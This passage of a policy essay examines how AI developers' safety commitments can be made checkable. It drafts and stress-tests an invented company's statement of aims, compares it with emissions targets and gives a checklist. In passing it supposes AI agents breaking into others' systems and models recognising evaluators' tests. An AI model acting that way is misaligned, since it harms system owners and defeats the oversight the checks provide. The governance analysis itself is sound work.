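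Disputes about particular promises are more informative. In 2025 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at a summit in Seoul, because it had delayed the safety report for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Wang and colleagues similarly disagreed with Meta, which counted its public releases as "information sharing", while they gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Most of this disagreement would have been settled if Google's commitment had included a deadline and Meta's had defined "information sharing".

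### Whether grades and promises changed anything

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index is already affecting discussions inside companies. As evidence, he pointed out that more than half now answer its survey, which few wanted to do at first. But answering a survey doesn't make a model safer, and xAI, which had taken part before, didn't respond this time.

Between the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI's score rose from 2.10 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind's from 1.76 to 2.01, while xAI's fell from 1.23 to 0.65. Anthropic's score hardly changed, from 2.64 to 2.66, in a year when the company removed its promise to pause. The institute changed some indicators and graders between editions, so small differences mean little.

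Some of the best evidence that a specific promise affected an AI company comes from Anthropic, which is not a neutral source. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that in May 2025 the company put in place the stronger safeguards its earlier policy called for. It also says the earlier policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months.

The policy plausibly helped Anthropic develop safeguards, because it specified them before Anthropic needed them and gave staff something definite to build. It is less certain that the policy led rivals to write their own, because the British government had also asked leading AI companies to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit.

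### What happened to corporate emissions targets

Many companies have set dated targets for their carbon emissions, which are much easier to measure than benefit to humanity. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms with targets that ended in 2020. It found that 633 met their targets, 88 failed, and the targets of the other 320 disappeared, so readers couldn't find out what had happened to them.

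The failure rate depends heavily on how the targets that disappeared are counted. Among firms with known outcomes, about 12% failed. If every firm whose target disappeared also missed it, the rate would be 39%.

Finnair, Finland's national airline, set a target for 2020 but didn't mention it in that year's financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair instead had two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

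Firms suffered little for missing their targets, though they had benefited from announcing them. Only three of the 88 failures received media coverage. An earlier version of the study, *Accountability of corporate emissions reduction targets*, reports no significant reaction to failure in financial markets, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Media sentiment and environmental ratings had both improved significantly when firms first announced their targets.

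One reason may be that journalists depended on the firms for information. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the media were more likely to report results that firms disclosed than to investigate independently. A firm could therefore avoid attention by not disclosing its results. Companies have still continued to set targets. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025.

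Leading AI developers get far more press attention than a typical firm with an emissions target, so their famous promises are unlikely to disappear unnoticed. A smaller developer's promises easily could, and so could a large developer's less prominent ones, such as an internal report due in April. The researchers could study more than a thousand firms because CDP, a non-profit, collects their environmental data in a common format, which makes those firms easier to follow than AI developers. An outside organisation could do something similar for AI by listing every developer's dated goals and publishing the status of each one on its deadline, including "no result reported".

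The study shows what happened to the targets but not whether they reduced emissions. Some of the 633 successful firms may have chosen targets they already expected to meet. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare firms that set targets with similar firms that did not.

### What nobody has tested yet

The goal-setting experiments, the ethics-code study and the emissions data are consistent with the conclusion that people respond to a specific aim when someone measures the result and tells them how they are doing. There is much less evidence that people respond to a document they have only read, or that companies suffer when they miss a public target. If that is right, drafters improving a statement of aims should probably spend most of their time specifying who will measure the results and when they will publish them, and less on the mission statement.

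No study has shown that specific aims make an AI developer behave differently than vague ones would. Anthropic's log of dated goals records what the company finished, but we can't tell from it what the company would have done without a log. Nor has anyone tested whether changing a mission statement affects later decisions, for example when OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return.

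A developer could run part of the missing experiment. It could randomly give half its engineering teams a target of fixing 95% of serious security faults within 14 days, and ask the other half to fix them as quickly as they can. It should also measure something that neither group has a target for, such as how many new faults each team reports, in case the teams with targets stop looking for problems. If teams respond as strongly as individuals do in the goal-setting research, the company would need about 25 to 90 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

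Testing the effect on whole companies is much harder because there are so few of them. California's main disclosure duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so researchers could compare developers just above and just below that line, but they might find only two or three on each side. They could still learn something by interviewing staff about particular decisions and asking for records made at the time. If a company delayed a model, for example, emails from that week might show whether managers discussed the published threshold or were waiting for more chips.

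## A complete statement, drafted and tested

Managers deciding whether to delay a model can follow a published threshold only if they can tell whether the model has reached it. A company can check whether its wording is clear enough by testing it on awkward cases before they happen. The statement below belongs to Fennimore AI, an invented company whose models are close to the best in the world.

### The draft

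> **Fennimore AI: statement of aims (invented)**
>
> In force from 1 January 2027
>
> **1. Purpose.** We develop AI so that people who can't afford expert help can get it.
>
> **2. Scope.** This statement binds Fennimore, its subsidiaries and anyone who licenses our models. It covers every model we train, released or not. A model is "high-risk" if it completes at least 40 of the 100 tasks in the attached cyberattack test, which the checker (see clause 7) runs every four weeks. "Use" includes use by our staff.
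>
> **3. Priorities.** Our beneficiaries are adults in the poorer half of the world's population. If aims conflict, clauses 4 and 5 come first, then our beneficiaries, then other users, then investors.
>
> **4. Safeguards.** We will not use or release a high-risk model unless its safeguards stop 95% of the checker's attempts to misuse it. If a model becomes high-risk before its safeguards meet that standard, we will stop training and using it within 24 hours, except to build and test safeguards. We will resume when the checker confirms that the safeguards meet the standard.
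>
> **5. Break-ins.** Our AI agents may not enter anyone's computer systems without permission. If one does, we will cut off internet access for all agents running on that model within 24 hours. We will restore it when the checker has run 3,000 tests without a break-in.
>
> **6. Targets.** By 31 December 2028, compared with 2026, we will raise:
>
> - the share of people in our free-access trial who solve a legal or money problem within three months, from 40% to 60%;
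> - the number of countries where any adult can use our best public model free for an hour a day, from 60 to 150;
> - the share of break-ins that we report to the organisation affected within 10 days, from 50% to 90%.
>
> If we miss a target by at least a fifth of the planned rise, our executives will forgo that year's bonuses and we will publish a new plan within 60 days.
>
> **7. Checker.** Our independent directors will appoint an outside checker for three years and pay it in advance. It may examine any model or record, interview any employee, and publish its findings without our approval. We may remove only details that would help attackers or competitors.
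>
> **8. Reports.** We will publish every result each 1 March and 1 September, and any stop within two days.
>
> **9. Changes.** We may change this statement after 60 days' public notice, giving the old wording and our reasons. No change applies to past events.

The purpose is vague, but the other clauses give readers something to check. The fixed test in clause 2 is easier to criticise. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still defines the threshold for automated AI research in words, and Anthropic conceded in the July revision that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Fennimore's test will probably misjudge some models too. But everyone will know on the day whether a model has scored 40, and the company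 can replace the test openly when a better one exists.

### A threshold reached with safeguards 70% complete

On 3 May 2027 the checker finds that a model in training completes 43 of the 100 tasks. Fennimore's engineers have finished seven of the ten safeguards they planned, so their project is 70% complete. In the checker's tests, those seven safeguards stop 82% of attempts to misuse the model.

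Clause 4 applies, because 43 is above 40 and 82% is below 95%. Fennimore must stop training and using the model by 4 May and announce the stop by 6 May. The 70% doesn't matter because the clause counts attempts stopped, not work done. If the clause had only required safeguards to be "in place", managers could have argued that seven out of ten was enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of OpenAI's safety policy, objects to this kind of gap, arguing that without a required level of assurance, the policy "isn't much of a commitment".

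The 95% standard is weaker than it looks. If each attempt at misuse had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^10). With the current safeguards, that chance is 86%. Fennimore would do better to base its standard on the share of determined attackers who fail, which would also give it a reason to block people who keep trying.

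The text leaves managers two other choices. They may use the model "to build and test safeguards" without limit. They could also train a second model and stop at a score of 39, which clause 2 would allow, though it would not be much safer.

Developers already face cases like this. Anthropic has warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In November it paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could keep up, according to Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest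 AI model*. Fennimore's clause lets outsiders work out when such a stop should begin and end.

### A target missed by a quarter

On 1 March 2029 Fennimore reports that 55% of the people in its free-access trial solved their problem within three months. It had planned a rise from 40% to 60%, so it fell short by 5 percentage points, a quarter of the planned rise.

Clause 6 applies, because a quarter is more than a fifth. The executives lose their 2028 bonuses, and Fennimore must publish a new plan by 30 April. This outcome depends on the words "of the planned rise". If the clause measured the shortfall against the target itself, 55% would be only about 8% short of 60%, and the executives would keep their bonuses.

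The result may also be worse than it looks. Fennimore chose the participants by lottery, so it can compare them with the applicants who missed out. Suppose 48% of those applicants also solved their problem, perhaps because other companies' models had become cheaper. Free access to Fennimore's model would then have added only seven points. The clause doesn't specify whether this comparison counts, so the company could still take credit for the full 15-point rise. The clause should have set the target as a 20-point gap between the two groups, which Fennimore would have missed by 65%.

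Clause 6 also leaves Fennimore free to choose an easier target in its new plan, though readers would see the old figure next to the new one.

### A rival releases a stronger model

In June 2027, while Fennimore's model is still stopped, a rival releases one that completes 61 of the 100 tasks. The rival's safeguards block only half of misuse attempts.

The draft has no exception for rivals, so clause 4 still applies and Fennimore has nothing new to publish until its September report. But under clause 9, the directors could give notice on 10 June that they were lowering the standard from 95% to 80%. Sixty days later, on 9 August, safeguards that stop 82% of attempts would be good enough and Fennimore could release the model. The rule that "no change applies to past events" might seem to prevent this, since the stop began in May, but Fennimore could reasonably argue that a release in August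 is a new event.

The draft fails here, because a constraint that managers can remove in 60 days won't hold when they most want to break it. They could argue that with the rival's model on sale, Fennimore's would add little to the danger. That may be true, but the rival could make the same argument about Fennimore's model a month later.

Real policies deal with this case differently. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. In this case, safeguards that stop 51% of attempts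 would meet that condition.

Anthropic's conditional promises wouldn't apply here, but its policy makes it harder to use rivals' behaviour as an excuse. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead. If rivals' behaviour is a major reason to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the decision.

Fennimore can borrow the idea of a harder approval and add a ban on changing the rules during a stop.

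| | Clause 9 |
|---|---|
| Old wording | "We may change this statement after 60 days' public notice, giving the old wording and our reasons. No change applies to past events." |
| New wording | "We may change this statement after 60 days' public notice, giving the old wording and our reasons. No change applies to past events. **We may not weaken clause 2, 4, 5, 7 or 9 during a stop. At other times, we may do so only if the checker has published its view of the added risk and two-thirds of our independent directors agree.**" |

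The new wording has to protect clause 9 itself, or the directors could repeal the protection first and then the safeguard standard. It also has to protect clause 7, or they could appoint a more lenient checker.

Under the new wording, Fennimore's model stays stopped until its safeguards reach 95%. The company can still spend more on safeguards or abandon the model. If the rival had released its model when no stop was in force, the directors could have lowered the standard, but only after the checker's estimate of the danger was public.

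The notice period is useful even when nobody is trying to escape a promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having published all the details it had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the main version history didn't mention that this promise had changed, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. If Anthropic had announced the change 60 days ahead, with the old wording beside the new, Obsolete would have had little to expose.

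### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

A company could adopt the revised draft in full and still be a bad place to build AGI. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what a good project would need. He wrote the document in November 2017 at an AI researcher's request. He grades each dimension from "token" through "improving" to "adequate", and in some cases "excellent".

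| Dimension | The "adequate" grade, in brief | What a statement can cover | What only conduct can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is | Who can overrule whom | Whether they understand it and accept a costly stop |
| Research closure | Everyone agrees to keep dangerous discoveries secret, and staff learn only what they need | What kinds of result the company withholds | Whether staff keep the secrets |
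| Strong operational security | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without unusual effort | A security standard and an outside test of it | Whether real thieves fail |
| Common good commitment | A long-run commitment to something like what humanity would want if it knew more, with not destroying humanity as the first priority | Beneficiaries and the order of priority | Whether the company gives up money for them |
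| Alignment mindset | Someone who can invent deep new safety measures leads the technical work, with almost unlimited backing | The assumptions behind the company's safety case | Whether the ideas are any good |
| Resources | A two-year lead over everyone else | Money, staff and computing power for safety | Whether the lead exists and how the company uses it |

Fennimore's draft partly covers command and the common good. It has no clause on secrecy, security or resources, and a longer version should at least set a security standard.

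Yudkowsky thinks commitment to the common good is one of the easier dimensions to get right, but warns that publishing a mission statement about moral humility isn't enough. Who is in command is harder to judge from a document. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, reads Anthropic's prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. To find out, a reader would therefore need to check the voting shares as well as the statement of aims.

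Alignment mindset depends most on people. Yudkowsky doubts that any fixed written advice would let a brilliant programmer with only ordinary caution succeed, because some of the ideas will turn out to be wrong and someone has to notice in time. That seems right, but the document's solution in 2017 was more or less to trust Yudkowsky or his colleague Nate Soares, with Paul Christiano as a possible third, and outsiders can't check a standard that depends on trusting particular people.

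One part of this dimension, the project's assumptions about alignment, does belong in a public text. In Yudkowsky's account, an adequate project has written these down and keeps checking that they are true. Fennimore could add: "Clause 4 assumes that our models can't recognise the checker's tests. The checker will examine this assumption every six months and publish the result."

Secrecy and public reporting are in tension. Yudkowsky thinks leaked AGI code would very probably lead to the destruction of the world, and therefore wants strict secrecy. People who think this less likely will accept more openness. Even on Yudkowsky's view, a company could publish a model's score of 43 without explaining how it trained the model.

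Yudkowsky also points out that when two projects merge, the combined project is only as closed as the more open of the two. This is a good reason for clause 2 to bind licensees, and OpenAI should have considered it before promising to assist a rival.

### What the statement would cost

Keeping to the 400-word statement takes more staff than writing it. Anthropic found even a three-month interval too short for thorough testing, so Fennimore's four weeks is probably unrealistic unless the checker can automate most of the work. Improving the safeguards takes many more people. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work when it announced in November that over 100 more, including some senior team leaders, would follow. A company of Fennimore's size might have to halt most other projects to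 do the same.

Some of what Fennimore publishes will help its competitors, who will learn on 6 May that its newest model is on hold. Attackers would also like to know that 18% of attempts get through. Anthropic leaves some details out of its public Frontier Safety Roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid describing its defences to potential attackers. Fennimore could similarly publish "below 95%" instead of the exact figure, which would still show that the stop has to continue. Clause 8 would then need an exception, because it promises "every result".

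The statement also creates legal risks. Anthropic warns investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If Fennimore secretly used a stopped model and somebody was harmed as a result, that person's lawyers could use clause 4 as evidence. Fennimore's shareholders could also object to clause 3, which puts investors last. If Fennimore is a Delaware public benefit corporation, that ranking could conflict with its directors' balancing duty, so its lawyers would probably want to add "as far as the law allows".

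OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Separate documents make it clearer which promises are legally required, but readers have to compare them to find out what the company will do.

Lost flexibility is likely to be the largest cost. If Fennimore's stopped model would have earned $20 million a week and the safeguards take 14 weeks to finish, clause 4 costs $280 million in delayed sales, and some customers who switch to the rival may never return. Tech Trenches quotes Dario Amodei as writing that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

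Investors may mind less than managers fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day its training delay made headlines, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. In any case, a stop condition that never cost the company anything would only forbid what it already didn't want to do. Fennimore should work out the likely cost before it publishes clause 4, and choose a weaker promise if it isn't willing to bear it.

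### A checklist for any developer's statement

The reader answers each question "yes", "partly" or "no", and copies out the words that justify the answer. If there are no such words, the answer is "no". Adding up the answers would be misleading, because excellent targets are worth little if nobody outside the company can see the results.

| Subject | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Are there more precise goals under the general purpose? | The mission statement is the only aim |
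| Terms | Would two readers agree on whether a borderline case fits the key terms? | "AGI", "safe" or "benefit" with no definition, test or judge |
| Scope | Do the promises cover subsidiaries, licensees and unreleased models? | They apply only to "deployment" |
| Beneficiaries | Can you tell who should gain and who might lose? | "Everyone" benefits |
| Priorities | Can you tell which aim gives way in a conflict? | The company will "balance" them |
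| Constraints | Is there anything the company won't do, however profitable? | "We may" or "where appropriate" |
| Stop conditions | Can you name the event, who determines it, what stops and what evidence ends the stop? | The company resumes when it is satisfied |
| Targets | Does each have a baseline, a value, a date and a source of data? | Counts of work done, with no result for the public |
| Misses | Does something definite follow a miss? | The company will "reflect" on it |
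| Checker | Can an outsider see the evidence and publish without approval? | The company can end the outsider's access at any time |
| Reports | Are the dates fixed, and do bad results have to appear? | Old goals disappear without a result |
| Changes | Do readers get notice, the old wording and the reasons? | The company can weaken a stop condition during a stop |
| Rivals | Do the main promises hold if a rival is careless? | One reckless company can release all the others |
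| Conduct | Has the company ever given up money or time to keep its word? | Its only examples cost it nothing |
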